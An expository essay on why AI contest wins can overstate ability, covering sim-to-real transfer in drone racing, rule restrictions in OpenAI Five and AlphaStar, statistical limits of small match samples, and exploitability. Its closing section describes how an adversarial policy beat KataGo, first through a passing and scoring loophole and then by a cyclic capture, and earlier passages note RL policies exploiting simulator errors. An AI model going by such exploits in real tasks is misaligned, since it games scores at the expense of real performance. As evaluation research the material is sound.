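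Muratore and colleagues prove that the bias can't be negative. In any simulator, the highest score is at least as high as the score of the policy that performs best in reality. Averaged over many simulators whose errors cancel out, that policy's score equals its real performance. The average highest score therefore can't be lower than the best real performance.

Reinforcement learning makes the problem worse because it keeps adjusting a policy instead of picking one from a fixed list. If an error in the simulated physics lets an impossible movement earn more reward, training shifts the policy towards that movement, and Muratore and colleagues warn that the resulting policy can damage a real robot. A contest held in the same simulator adds another round of selection, because the entrant who scores highest there wins.

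Muratore and colleagues tested policies on two laboratory machines, one that tilts a plate to keep a ball at its centre and one that moves a cart to keep a pole upright. Policies trained in a single simulator, built from the manufacturer's specifications, solved both tasks in that simulator. On the real machines, where each policy had 40 trials with the ball, they succeeded in only 2 of those trials and never with the pole. Policies trained across many varied simulators mostly succeeded. The experiment doesn't show how many failures occurred because training had exploited a simulator error and how many because ordinary errors had accumulated, since both would make a policy fail.

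### Three remedies and their limits

Engineers can measure the real system and put the results into the simulator, a process called system identification. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple example from MAVLab, a drone laboratory at Delft University of Technology. The team took the propellers off a drone and threw it spinning into the air, so that they could work out from its gyroscope readings how its mass was distributed. Swift's developers used flight logs to model their drone's low-level controller, and their simulator could then predict individual motor commands to within 1%.

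Accurate measurements cannot correct for an effect that a simulator's equations leave out. Muratore and colleagues suspected that wear on a plastic gear, which their simulator did not model, was part of the reason their cart behaved differently from the simulation. Measurements also go out of date. The camera on MAVLab's drone sat in a flexible mount, and its angle changed after any impact or repair, so the team had to re-estimate it each time.

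Domain randomisation trains a policy with many different masses, levels of friction and delays, because the true values are uncertain. The policy has to learn behaviour that works with all of them. This also reduces the optimisation bias, because an error in one version of the simulator is unlikely to favour the same policy in the others. Muratore and colleagues prove that the expected bias falls as the number of versions grows. *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021) proves that, for simulators that meet certain mathematical conditions, the average performance gap per step between a policy trained this way and the best possible policy approaches zero as the task gets longer.

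Such guarantees require the real world to resemble one of the simulated versions. Muratore and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can ensure this for a physical system. For example, varying the friction in a simulator will never reproduce the effect of a loose cable. Randomisation can also make a policy cautious, because a policy trained on many simulated drones has to avoid movements that are safe for a light drone but may crash a heavy one.

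A residual model keeps the simulator's equations and adds a correction fitted to measurements of where the simulator differs from reality. It can capture effects that nobody has written an equation for, but the correction is reliable only under conditions like those measured. Swift, which beat human champions in 2022, shows both the strength and the limits of this approach.

### Swift

Swift raced on an indoor track with seven square gates and a 75-metre lap. It estimated its position using a camera and an inertial sensor, which measures acceleration and rotation. Software estimated the drone's movement from the inertial readings and the changes between successive images, but at high speed the images blurred and the estimate drifted. A neural network detected the corners of the gates in the images. Swift had a map of the track, so it could calculate its position from where a gate appeared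 in the image. A Kalman filter, a standard method for combining uncertain measurements, used these sightings to correct the drift.

Kaufmann and colleagues first trained the control policy with 100 simulated drones in parallel. This took 50 minutes on one workstation and covered 100 million steps. The policy then flew the real track using motion capture, while the onboard sensors recorded what Swift would have perceived. Three runs, about 50 seconds of flight in all, provided the data for the residual models.

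The team used different models for errors in perception and errors in motion. Errors in the position estimate varied randomly from run to run, so the team fitted a Gaussian process, a statistical model that can generate many plausible patterns of error. Errors in the simulated motion were nearly the same each time, so the team corrected them using the average error from the five recorded moments most similar to the current one. The policy then trained for another 20 million steps in the corrected simulator. A second round of flights and corrections changed the policy's lap time by only about 0.02 seconds.

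Kaufmann and colleagues also tested how much these corrections mattered by comparing Swift with three methods that lacked them. The first was a similar learned policy trained in an idealised simulator, with simple physics and exact positions. The second added domain randomisation. The third computed the fastest possible path in advance and used a conventional controller to follow it. The team ran all four in the idealised simulator, then with realistic physics, then with realistic sensor errors, and finally with both.

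In the idealised simulator, every method finished, and the precomputed path gave the fastest lap. In the other three settings, Swift finished with only slightly slower laps, while no other method completed a lap. The precomputed path would therefore have won a contest in the idealised simulator, even though it could not finish a lap under more realistic conditions.

This comparison favoured Swift, as Kaufmann and colleagues partly acknowledge. It took place in simulation, with sensor errors from the same residual model Swift had trained with. The team therefore let the other methods use that model too. The other methods then completed more of the track, but only Swift finished reliably. The experiment shows that the corrections helped under these conditions, but it is weaker evidence of how the other methods would have performed on the real track.

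The real races were a stronger test. Swift faced three human champions, who had a week to practise on the track, and won 15 of 25 races. It beat Alex Vanover in 5 of 9, Thomas Bitmatta in 4 of 7 and Marvin Schaepper in 6 of 9. Its best race time was half a second faster than any human's. It left the start 120 milliseconds before the pilots on average, and it took tighter turns.

Only 2 of Swift's 10 losses happened because it was too slow. It lost 4 by hitting a gate and 4 by colliding with its opponent, which it couldn't detect. This also meant it couldn't slow down when it was safely ahead, as human pilots do to reduce the risk of a crash.

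Kaufmann and colleagues name two further limits. The gate detector and residual models were built with data from a track with a particular appearance, so a change in lighting could make the system fail. Swift had also never trained to recover from a crash, whereas human pilots can keep flying if the drone still works. Both limits follow from how the team closed the sim-to-real gap. Fifty seconds of data were enough because they came from the same track, drone and sensors as the races.

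### Abu Dhabi

An event in Abu Dhabi in April 2025 removed some of Swift's advantages. The Abu Dhabi Autonomous Racing League and the Drone Champions League ran the event and chose the hall. They supplied the drones, each with a single camera and an inertial sensor, and banned motion capture and precise measurement of the track. Fourteen teams reached the finals, according to Gulf News' *AI drone beats human pilot in Abu Dhabi’s $1 million prize pool*. They had to fly two laps through 11 gates with openings 1.5 metres wide.

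MAVLab won the main time trial and then the knockout tournament between AI systems and human pilots. Its best time was 16.56 seconds, and it reached about 100 kilometres per hour. *Drift-Corrected Monocular VIO and Perception-Aware Planning for Autonomous Drone Racing* (2025) describes another team's system, which reached 43.2 kilometres per hour in the time trial. Every team had the same type of drone, so the software must account for most of the difference.

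Without motion capture, MAVLab could not build a residual model as Swift's developers had. It relied mainly on domain randomisation, varying most of the drone's physical properties by 40% or 50% in training. The policy was a small neural network that sent commands directly to the motors 500 times a second. In the fastest flight, the measured forces differed substantially from the simulator's standard values, sometimes by more than 30%, but the drone stayed stable.

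In Kaufmann and colleagues' test, by contrast, the policy with domain randomisation could not finish a lap. MAVLab probably did better partly because it began with a better simulator, to which it had added aerodynamic effects seen in earlier high-speed flights. Randomisation may work better when the simulator is already roughly right.

Bahnam and colleagues also ran each policy 100 times in simulators with randomly varied properties, and each succeeded about 90% of the time. The real completion times were close to the simulated averages because the simulator modelled the drone's motion well. But the simulated crash rates were a poor guide to the real ones, because the simulator left out errors in estimating the drone's position from camera images. The policy that won the time trial completed only 5 of its 7 real flights.

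Both of that policy's crashes happened because the drone manoeuvred so hard, and vibrated so much, that its accelerometer exceeded its 16 *g* limit and gave wildly wrong readings. Randomising physical properties in the simulator would not have covered this fault. MAVLab fixed it by comparing each reading with the acceleration that the simulator's equations predicted, and using the prediction when the two differed too much. With this change, the policy completed three flights out of three.

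Camera interference caused other failures. A cable bent under acceleration and touched other hardware, which corrupted between 8% and 75% of the images in ten recorded flights. The drone could finish the course with half its images corrupted, because the software rejected sightings that did not match a gate's expected position. Two flights ended in crashes, one after the camera failed completely.

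MAVLab's drone won the tournament over three races. It finished the first two in 17.18 and 16.59 seconds, while its opponents recorded no time. Neither contestant recorded a time in the final. The pilots it met in the last two rounds took between 19.71 and 24.07 seconds in other races they finished, so the drone was clearly faster over a completed course. But three races are too few to show how often it would win.

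In a separate race between four AI drones, MAVLab's drone caught up with a slower one and flew into it because its software could not detect other drones. MAVLab's drone finished third. By January 2026 MAVLab had evidently improved on this, since it won the main multi-drone race at the league's next championship (DroneDJ, 2026).

At that championship, Minchan Kim, the world champion in drone racing, beat an AI drone from a different team, TII Racing, in a best-of-nine series. They won four races each, and Kim took the last when the AI drone struck a gate, according to Fast Company Middle East. TII Racing had set the fastest lap of the event. Collisions also decided most of Swift's losses, and they are the kind of permanent mistake that produces the simulation lemma's worst case.

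Neither a 5–4 result nor three knockout races show whether Kim or the AI is better. MAVLab's victory was back in the news in October 2026, in DeGeurin (2026), *An AI-racing drone beat the best humans and set a world record*, and Live Science's *World's fastest AI-powered racing drone outflies the best human pilots*. Both headlines make a general claim about the best human pilots, although one of those pilots had beaten a leading AI nine months earlier.

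### From a known track to an unknown place

The victories of Swift and MAVLab's drone show that a policy trained in simulation can control a real drone at its physical limits. But both systems were given the gates' locations, so neither had to work out where to go. MAVLab's software also relied on the gates being rectangular, whereas Bahnam and colleagues note that humans can adapt to other shapes without training.

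The AI Grand Prix, a new contest in the United States, made the course less predictable. The defence company Anduril founded it with the Drone Champions League and other partners, offering $500,000 in prizes and a job at Anduril. Teams first competed in a simulator, and the best then raced identical real drones in California for places in a final in Ohio.

The organisers described the simulated rounds in advance on the AI Grand Prix website. The first round had a few highlighted gates in plain surroundings, and the second had a harder course set in a 3D scan of a real place. Neither had any wind. The drones would receive at most rough gate positions and would have to find the gates by camera. Teams could try the course whenever they liked during the qualifying period, and the teams with the fastest valid times advanced. The organisers expected the software to carry over to the real drone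 with "some adaptation".

About 3,000 teams entered and 15 reached California, Brejlová reports in *Z tisíc týmů až mezi deset nejlepších*, an article for the Czech website Lupa.cz. Nobody there knew in advance exactly where the gates would be. A team from Kazakhstan flew its drone at full speed into the frame of the first gate, and it broke apart. The Czech team, Remānguys, had its drone find one gate, fly carefully through it and only then look for the next, which one of the founders compared to a robot vacuum cleaner moving around a flat. The team came ninth, which was enough to reach the final.

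The simulator and the physical round rewarded different behaviour. A team that crashed in simulation lost little more than the time needed for another attempt, so the simulator favoured fast, risky flying. In the physical round in California, each team had four drones and was out once it had wrecked them all. Remānguys had two working drones left by the end. The simulated ranking was also open to optimisation bias, since a team could keep trying until a risky run happened to succeed. A team's qualifying time was therefore better evidence of how fast its software could fly when all went well than of whether it would finish a real course.

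The Ohio final was less than a month away when Brejlová wrote. It may be a weaker test of how drones handle unfamiliar places than the California round, because AI Grand Prix's *Official Rules* let finalists train and refine their software on the final course before race day.

| Event | What the AI knew about the course | Preparation on the real course | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swift, 2022 | Map of the gates | Flights with motion capture | 15 wins in 25 races against champions |
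| MAVLab, April 2025 | Map of the gates | Flights with onboard sensors only | Won three knockout races against champions |
| AI Grand Prix, California, 2026 | No exact gate positions | Testing and refinement on site | Ten of 15 teams advanced, one of them with slow, cautious flying |

The table can't show how much an unfamiliar course slows drones down, because the teams, drones and rules all differed between events, and the California contest had no human pilots for comparison. But the Czech team's approach fits a wider pattern that Bahnam and colleagues describe, in which fully autonomous drones outside racing still tend to fly slowly.

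Even in California, the drones were looking for gates in a hall with steady lighting. Many of the jobs people have in mind for such drones would have neither gates nor steady lighting. The founders of Remānguys, for example, became interested in autonomous flight because they wanted to keep human drone pilots away from the front line in a war. A drone there would have to recognise its destination without a frame around it, in wind, smoke and changing light. Bahnam and colleagues think that removing the dependence on gates would open the way to many more real-world uses. For Swift's approach, Kaufmann and colleagues recommend training the gate detector and the residual model of perception in more diverse conditions. That would require real flights in many places, which would sacrifice part of the appeal of simulation, since Swift needed less than a minute of real data.

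## Restricted rules: Dota 2 and StarCraft II

The rules of a contest can make a victory look broader than it is, even when a policy competes in the same game it trained in and simulator error plays no part. The best-known cases date from 2018 and 2019, when OpenAI's system for the video game Dota 2 and DeepMind's system for StarCraft II beat leading professionals. Both developers changed the rules along the way, so the results give some idea of how the rules affected the outcomes.

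### OpenAI Five

In Dota 2, two teams of five players try to destroy each other's base. Each player controls a hero, a character with its own abilities, and earns gold to buy items that make the hero stronger. A team sees only the parts of the map near its own units and buildings. Before the game, the teams draft their heroes, usually by taking turns picking from a roster that had 117 at the time.

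OpenAI Five used five copies of one neural network, each controlling a hero, and learned through self-play. It began beating amateur teams in June 2018, under rules that OpenAI (2018) disclosed along with the results. Both teams had to use the same five heroes. Players could not place wards, which reveal hidden parts of the map, or fight Roshan, a monster that drops an item for reviving a dead hero. The rules also banned invisibility, several items, and anything that gave a player extra units to control. Each hero had an invulnerable courier to bring items from the shop, whereas in the normal game a team shared one courier that enemies could kill.

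Inverse objected that wards and Roshan are essential even in average-level games. OpenAI Five could use both by August, and OpenAI lifted more restrictions before it played the world champions the following April.

| Date | Heroes | Couriers per team | Main remaining bans | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2018 | Same five for both teams | Five, invulnerable | Wards, Roshan, invisibility, extra units, several items | Beat amateur teams |
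| 5 August 2018 | Pool of 18 | Five, invulnerable | Extra units, two items | Won 2–1 against strong players |
| 22–23 August 2018 | Line-ups set by a third party | One, mortal | Extra units, two items | Lost both games to professionals |
| 13 April 2019 | Pool of 17 | One, mortal | Items that give a player extra units | Beat the world champions 2–0 |

In August, OpenAI Five lost at The International, the game's annual championship, first to paiN Gaming, one of the top 18 teams in the world, and then to a team of Chinese stars. According to OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018), the five couriers had shaped the system's whole style of play. They delivered a constant supply of healing items, so its heroes could keep attacking when they would normally have had to retreat. The system had trained with a single courier for only six days before the championship.

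OpenAI did not believe that the courier change caused the losses. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) records that on 9 August the professional team Team Secret had already beaten OpenAI Five 2–1 in private games that still used five couriers. Stronger opponents are therefore enough to explain the defeats. PC Gamer's *Open AI bots fall to human Dota 2 players at The International* reports that both teams at the championship also trapped the AI's heroes in situations they had not learned to escape.

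OpenAI then trained the system for much longer, using eight times as much computation in total. OpenAI reported that the new version won 99.9% of its games against the one that had lost in August. In April 2019, the new version beat OG, the reigning world champions, in two games that lasted 38 and 21 minutes.

### What a small pool leaves out

With 17 heroes, the first team can choose its five in 6,188 ways and the second can choose from the remaining 12 in 792 ways, which gives 4,900,896 possible line-ups. With all 117 heroes, the same calculation gives 167,549,733 × 134,153,712, or about 22 quadrillion. The match against OG therefore allowed about one in every 4.6 billion of the full game's line-ups.

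That ratio exaggerates how much simpler the restricted game was, because many line-ups play out similarly and a policy can apply what it learned from one to another. The number of hero pairs may be a better measure, since much of the difficulty comes from how two heroes' abilities combine or counter each other. A pool of 17 heroes has 136 pairs, and the full roster has 6,786, about 50 times as many.

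Berner and colleagues tried to measure the difficulty of adding heroes by training small versions of the system with hero pools of different sizes. Early training was only about 20% slower with 80 heroes than with 17. But they scored every version in games that used only the heroes from the smallest pool, so the experiment measured how much the extra heroes slowed learning of the original ones and did not test how well the system played the extra ones.

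OpenAI tried to enlarge the hero pool for the OG match. After several weeks of training with up to 25 heroes, the system played the new ones at about the 95th percentile of players, far below professionals, and was improving too slowly to be ready in time. OpenAI thought the problem was solvable and suggested several possible causes, including too small a network and too little training.

The small pool also gave OpenAI Five an advantage before play began. The system could estimate its chance of winning from the first moments of a game, so its developers calculated this estimate for every possible line-up. A search program then used these estimates to choose the best pick at each turn of the draft. At a million line-ups per second, the same calculation for the full roster would take about 700 years, so drafting from it would have required a different method. Professionals had spent years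 learning to draft from the full roster, and much of that knowledge was no use with 17 heroes. GosuGamers' *OpenAI next TI champions?* notes that the OG match did not follow Captains Mode, the usual professional format.

The August match against strong players suggests how much the draft could matter. After the first draft, human observers thought the line-ups were about even, but the system estimated its chance of winning at 95% and won in under 22 minutes. It had learned to make these estimates mainly by playing against itself, so the figure mostly reflected the heroes and not the skill of the people controlling them. For the third game, OpenAI (2018) let the audience choose the AI's heroes, and they deliberately chose badly. The system estimated its chance at 2.9% and lost. The same two teams could therefore produce opposite results on the same day, depending on who drafted. A human team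 would also have struggled with those heroes, so the defeat is not evidence of a special weakness in the system.

### The public games

Two games against OG could not show whether ordinary players would find a way to beat the system, so OpenAI let anyone play against it online from 18 to 21 April 2019, under the same restrictions on heroes and items. The system won 7,215 of 7,257 games, or 99.4%. It lost the other 42 to 29 teams, so at least one team won more than once.

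Berner and colleagues counted a game as a win if the human team abandoned it, which happened 3,140 times. Some teams left straight after a bad draft, and a few probably had technical problems. Without these games, the system won 4,075 of 4,117, or 99.0%, so counting them makes little difference to the win rate.

The 99.4% figure is a share of games, but some accounts report it as a share of players. Berner and colleagues themselves write at one point that the system defeated 99.4% of human players, and DeepMind's StarCraft paper gives the figure as 99.4% of online players. The players had also chosen to take part, so they were not a random sample of Dota players.

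### Seeing the whole game at once

A human Dota player sees only part of the map on screen and has to click to check other areas or see what an opponent is carrying. OpenAI Five instead received about 16,000 values directly from the game several times a second. Berner and colleagues were careful to include only information that a person could also obtain, but the system received all of it at once. They did not think this biased the comparison much. They also used these values because producing images for every training game would have multiplied the computing power required.

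OpenAI did reduce another advantage, the system's reaction speed. It raised the average reaction time from 80 milliseconds in June 2018 to 200 in July. OpenAI saw no change in how the system played, and concluded that the system's strength came from teamwork more than reflexes. The final version took between 167 and 267 milliseconds to react, compared with about 250 for a person in a simple laboratory test. Berner and colleagues acknowledge that people probably react more slowly than that during a game.

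DeepMind's AlphaStar is a better test of how much the interface matters, because DeepMind later made it use the in-game camera. In StarCraft II, each player runs an economy, builds an army that can reach hundreds of units and tries to destroy the opponent's buildings. Players choose one of three races, Terran, Protoss or Zerg, each with its own units. The screen shows only one area of the map in detail, so players have to divide their attention between distant places.

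In December 2018 AlphaStar beat two professionals, Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, 5–0 each. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) said the matches took place "without any game restrictions". This was true of the game's rules, but every game used the same map and both sides played Protoss. Playing Protoss mattered most for TLO, who specialised in Zerg, though MaNa was among the world's ten strongest Protoss players. AlphaStar also saw every visible unit on the map at once, as if it had zoomed out much further than a person can. It still could not see areas its own units had not scouted.

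DeepMind then trained a version that had to move a camera and could see details only on its virtual screen. In January 2019 MaNa beat it in the only game they played. *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration* (2019), a report on a StarCraft community site, combined this game with the ten earlier ones in its headline. A reader objected that the record was 10–0 without the camera and 0–1 with it.

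The reader was right to separate the results, but one defeat doesn't show that the camera caused the loss. The new version was a prototype trained for seven days. The report also attributes MaNa's victory to careful scouting and strong unit choices, which would have worked whatever view of the map his opponent had.

DeepMind argued that the camera made little difference, because the new version was almost as strong as one without it in games between AI systems. Both had internal ratings above 7,000, well above DeepMind's estimates for the two professionals. It concluded that AlphaStar had won through better decisions rather than faster clicking, faster reactions or its view of the map. But games between AI systems are weak evidence of how a system will do against people, who may find different weaknesses. Later versions that played the public were rated between 5,835 and 6,275. They played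 under tighter limits and on more maps, so the ratings are not strictly comparable, but they are a reason to doubt the internal ones.

A later experiment did find that agents won less often when they had to use the camera. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues tested agents that had only learned to imitate people. Against the strongest of the game's built-in opponents tested, these agents won 96% of games when they could see the whole map and 87% when they used the camera.

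### Averages and bursts

StarCraft players often measure speed in actions per minute. AlphaStar averaged 277 in its ten victories, compared with 390 for MaNa and 678 for TLO, so it looked slower than both. Five days after publishing these figures, DeepMind clarified that TLO's number was high partly because he used rapid-fire keys, which register many actions from a single press, and that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster than either player's.

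Such bursts don't show up in an average over a whole game. An agent that averages 280 actions per minute for ten minutes makes 2,800 in total. If it makes 220 per minute for the first nine and a half minutes, it has 710 left for a final 30-second battle, a rate of 1,420 per minute. Much of a StarCraft game is routine building, but a short battle can decide the result. A player who can pull back each damaged unit just before it dies may win that battle with the weaker army. The actions are also more useful if each one hits its target, as with the forward gun attacks in AlphaDogfight.

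For the next version, DeepMind limited AlphaStar to 22 actions in any five seconds, including camera movements. The game's own counter can record one of these actions as up to three, so the limit allows at most 792 actions per minute by that count. A limit over five seconds is much stricter than one over a whole game. AlphaStar could still take all 22 actions in one second and then wait four seconds, but Vinyals and colleagues report that its actual peaks were well below those of human players.

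DeepMind also tested different limits on how fast AlphaStar could act, using games between AI systems. Stricter limits made AlphaStar weaker, as expected, but so did looser ones. The researchers suggest that an agent allowed to act faster may spend its training perfecting small fights and learn fewer strategies.

### Grandmaster

The new version could play all three races. It competed on the game's public European server under anonymous accounts, against people who had agreed they might be matched against it. The final agents played 30 games with each race and reached Grandmaster, the highest league, with ratings above those of 99.8% of the roughly 90,000 ranked players.

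This was a fairer test than the matches in December, though some differences remained. AlphaStar still received a list of units instead of an image, and it could select groups of units anywhere on the map more flexibly than people can. Vinyals and colleagues write that it did not seem to exploit this, because it had learned from human games. They based that partly on a statement by TLO, who had helped set the limits. In DeepMind's second post titled *AlphaStar* (2019), TLO described the games as "very fair". He was also one of the paper's authors, so his expert opinion was not independent. MaNa, who was not an author, approved of the new limits but could still spot weaknesses.

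AlphaStar played on only the four maps it had trained on, out of the server's seven. Human players could also exclude up to three maps, so this was within the normal rules. The anonymous accounts mattered more, because opponents could not study AlphaStar and return with a plan. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that their test did not measure how well AlphaStar would hold up against opponents who played it repeatedly.

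Observers disagreed about how strong AlphaStar was. Jon Dodge, an AI researcher at Oregon State University, told Scientific American that it was essentially superhuman. But Rock Paper Shotgun's *We spoke to Google about their AI that can play at StarCraft* noted that it could not beat the very best players. A player in the top 0.15% of 90,000 could still rank below more than a hundred others. By that measure, the ten earlier wins over professionals had overstated how well AlphaStar could play the full game under limits closer to a person's.

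### Which side a restriction helps

Developers often restrict a game so that they can train a system for it with the time and computers they have. These restrictions don't always favour the AI. OpenAI banned items that give a player extra units because supporting them would have taken more engineering. Computers tend to be good at controlling many units precisely, so the ban may have removed one of the AI's strengths. Fixed scripts also chose which items OpenAI Five bought and which abilities it improved, and Berner and colleagues believe it would have played better without the scripts.

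Other restrictions remove the part of the task where people are stronger. The small hero pool cut the cost of training, but it also took away much of the professionals' advantage in knowledge and gave them fewer ways to create an unfamiliar situation. AlphaStar's view of the whole map made its task easier and spared it from having to divide its attention, a skill people spend years practising. The developers' reason for a restriction is therefore weak evidence of which side it helped.

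The most direct way to find out whether a win depended on a restriction is to lift the restriction and play again. The new games test the winning policy only if the AI plays them without retraining. Otherwise, they test whether the same method can produce another winner. OpenAI and DeepMind nearly always retrained, so their later successes are mainly evidence about their methods. The existing policy's performance matters more to someone deciding whether to deploy a particular system, unless the job also allows months of further training.

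### Disclosure and what remained

OpenAI's defence was that it had disclosed the restrictions and was working to remove them. It did list them in its June 2018 announcement, where it also said that the limited heroes made the game "very different" from elite play. It set the goal of facing professionals with only the hero pool restricted.

OpenAI came close to that goal. It lifted the bans on wards, Roshan and invisibility within about two months, replaced the five couriers, and later added the two missing items. It kept up with changes to the game, moving to a new version eight days before the OG match. But the hero pool stayed small, shrinking from 18 heroes to 17 because an update had changed one hero's abilities too much. The scripts, the direct access to data and the ban on extra units also remained.

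Berner and colleagues describe all of this in their paper but not in its abstract, which says that the system showed "superhuman performance on a difficult task". Readers of the abstract alone would not learn that the world champions lost at a version of the game with 100 of its heroes missing. DeepMind has a stronger case, since by October 2019 it had added the camera, the other races and the stricter limit on actions. Under these conditions, its system ranked among the best few hundred players in Europe, a more modest result than its earlier ten straight wins over professionals.

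Berner and colleagues also speculate that their methods could solve any continuous contest between two teams, as long as developers can run hundreds of thousands of copies of it at once, which is possible for few jobs outside games.

### Language models as players

Each system could play only the game it had trained on. Newer contests also include general-purpose language models, which have had no special training for the game. In *A Robot is Sprinting Towards You*, Liang (2026) had eleven of these models play 30 rounds of a simple battle royale, a game in which the last player alive wins. Grok 4.1 Fast won 43% of the rounds, but 30 rounds are too few for a reliable ranking, and the article appeared on the blog of OpenRouter, which sells access to such models.

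Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept proposing alliances and telling the other players where it was. That is a poor strategy when only one player can survive, but Liang would prefer such a model for most real uses. A different rule, such as a shared prize for surviving teams, might have favoured the model.

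## The choice of opponent and the number of games

A contest with realistic information, physics and rules can still mislead, because its score comes from a limited number of games against particular opponents. If there are too few games, the win rate against those opponents is uncertain. Too narrow a choice of opponents also hides weaknesses that others could find, and playing more games against the same people does not solve that problem.

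### How much a score can prove

Suppose a system wins each game with the same probability *p*, whatever happened in the other games. It then wins five in a row with probability *p*⁵. If it is exactly as good as its opponent, *p* is 50%, and it still wins all five games one time in 32.

A 95% confidence interval gives the range of win rates reasonably compatible with a result. The exact version, called the Clopper-Pearson interval, excludes win rates so low that a result at least this good would occur less than 2.5% of the time, and win rates so high that a result at least this bad would be equally rare. For five wins in five games, the lower limit is 48%, the solution to *p*⁵ = 0.025.

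| Result | Exact 95% interval for the win rate |
|---|---|
| OpenAI Five against OG, 2 of 2 | 16% to 100% |
| Heron's agent against Banger, 5 of 5 | 48% to 100% |
| AlphaStar against two professionals, 10 of 10 | 69% to 100% |
| Swift against three pilots, 15 of 25 | 39% to 79% |

Swift's interval includes 50%, so even 25 races don't rule out that the pilots were better. A system would need 36 straight wins to raise the lower limit above 90%.

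Even these wide intervals are valid only if the games are independent, which they rarely are. People learn from one game to the next, and an agent that always opens with the same attack may keep winning until someone learns to counter it. In the extreme case, where the first game determines the results of all the others, five wins provide no more information than one, and the interval for one win in one game runs from 2.5% to 100%.

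The intervals also apply only to the opponents who played. Suppose a system wins 60% of its games against people on average, but its win rate varies from person to person with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. If an evaluator plays it once against each of 25 people, the estimate will typically be off by about 10 points. With 25 games against a single person, the typical error is 22 points. With 1,000 games against that person it is still 20, because the extra games make the estimate of the system's win rate against that person almost exact but show very little about how it does against anyone else.

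### Exploitability

A larger sample of people improves the estimate of the average, but an average can hide an opponent who wins nearly every time. Exploitability measures this worst case. For a fixed policy *P* in a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss:

exploitability of *P* = max over *O* of *U*(*O*, *P*) − *V*

*U*(*O*, *P*) is the average payoff that an opponent *O* earns against *P*, and *V* is what the opponent would earn if both sides played perfectly. The maximum covers every possible opponent, including one designed to beat *P*.

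In rock-paper-scissors, if a win scores 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, then *V* is 0. Suppose a policy plays rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each.

| Opponent always plays | Policy wins | Draws | Policy loses | Opponent's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scissors | 50% | 25% | 25% | −0.25 |
| Rock | 25% | 50% | 25% | 0 |
| Paper | 25% | 25% | 50% | +0.25 |

An opponent who mixes moves earns an average of these payoffs, so no opponent can expect more than 0.25 per round, which is the policy's exploitability. Over 100 rounds, the policy would finish about 25 points ahead of the scissors player and 25 behind the paper player. A contest against only the scissors player would end in a clear victory and wouldn't reveal the weakness.

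In rock-paper-scissors, a policy that plays each move a third of the time has an exploitability of zero, but on average it only breaks even against every opponent, including one who favours scissors. If most opponents favour scissors, a policy that favours rock earns more, even though it is exploitable.

Nobody can calculate exploitability exactly for a game like Go, which has about 10¹⁷² possible positions. Researchers can instead train an opponent against the policy and measure how often it wins, which gives a minimum because a better opponent might exist. If the players take each colour equally often, two perfect players would each win half their games. An opponent that wins 97% of its games against the policy therefore shows an exploitability of at least 47 percentage points, out of a possible 50.

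### When strength runs in a circle

Rock-paper-scissors is non-transitive, which means A can beat B and B can beat C while C beats A. In such a game, a player that beats a strong opponent may still lose to a weaker one.

Elo ratings, which chess organisations use to rank players, cannot represent a circle of this kind. They give each player a single number *R* and predict A's win rate against B from the difference:

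win rate = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*_B − *R*_A)/400))

Suppose A beats B in 90% of games, B beats C in 90% and C beats A in 90%. If they all play each other equally often, each wins half its games, so all three receive the same rating. The rating formula then predicts 50% for every pairing, which is wrong by 40 percentage points each time. A rating also reflects only the opponents a player has met, so a weakness that none of them exploits does not lower it.

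Self-play can hide the same problem during training. If a policy always plays rock, a new version trained to beat it will play paper, the next will play scissors, and the one after that will play rock again. Each version beats its predecessor every time, so the results would look like constant progress even though the fourth version plays exactly as the first did. Developers reduce this risk by keeping earlier versions as opponents. Some idealised forms of self-play provably reach an exploitability of zero, but the practical forms have no such guarantee.

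Czarnecki and colleagues argued in 2020 that games like Go become more transitive as skill increases, so circles in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A should matter less among very strong players. If so, a program far above human level should rarely lose to a player that an amateur can beat.

### The attack on KataGo

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) found a clear counterexample in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, each trying to control more of the board. A player captures a group of stones by surrounding it completely. Wang and colleagues attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program, which had learned through self-play. KataGo had beaten ELF OpenGo, a program that had won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 professionals.

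KataGo's neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search then looks ahead from the most promising moves. Visits per move measure the amount of search. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo was already much stronger than the best human players when it used 4,096 visits.

The researchers trained a program, the adversary, by playing it against a frozen copy of KataGo. It learned only from its own moves, so that it would find ways to beat KataGo instead of imitating it. It looked ahead by using KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It could submit any position to the network but had no access to the network's internal values. The adversary started by playing randomly against early, weak versions of KataGo and faced stronger ones as its win rate rose.

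The first adversary took one corner of the board and left stray stones in the areas that KataGo controlled. KataGo's network predicted a win, so KataGo passed, and the adversary passed too, which ended the game. Under the computer rules that KataGo used, areas with stray stones in them did not count for KataGo, so the adversary won. It beat KataGo in 1,047 of 1,048 games when KataGo played without search. The researchers then barred KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer change the outcome, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games that followed.

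This first attack depended on a scoring technicality, but the next one did not. The researchers repeated the training against the corrected KataGo, using about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo itself. The new adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the original KataGo at 4,096 visits, with an interval of 96% to 98%. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo used 10 million visits, which take more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

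The adversary first builds a small group of stones, and KataGo surrounds it with a ring of stones. The adversary then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. KataGo usually has many chances to save the ring, but its network typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. In five positions the researchers examined, KataGo still chose a losing move after a billion visits.

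The adversary is a poor Go player, even though it beats KataGo, which beats professionals. One of the researchers, a novice, beat the adversary, and it ranked at about novice level after more than 2,300 games on a public server.

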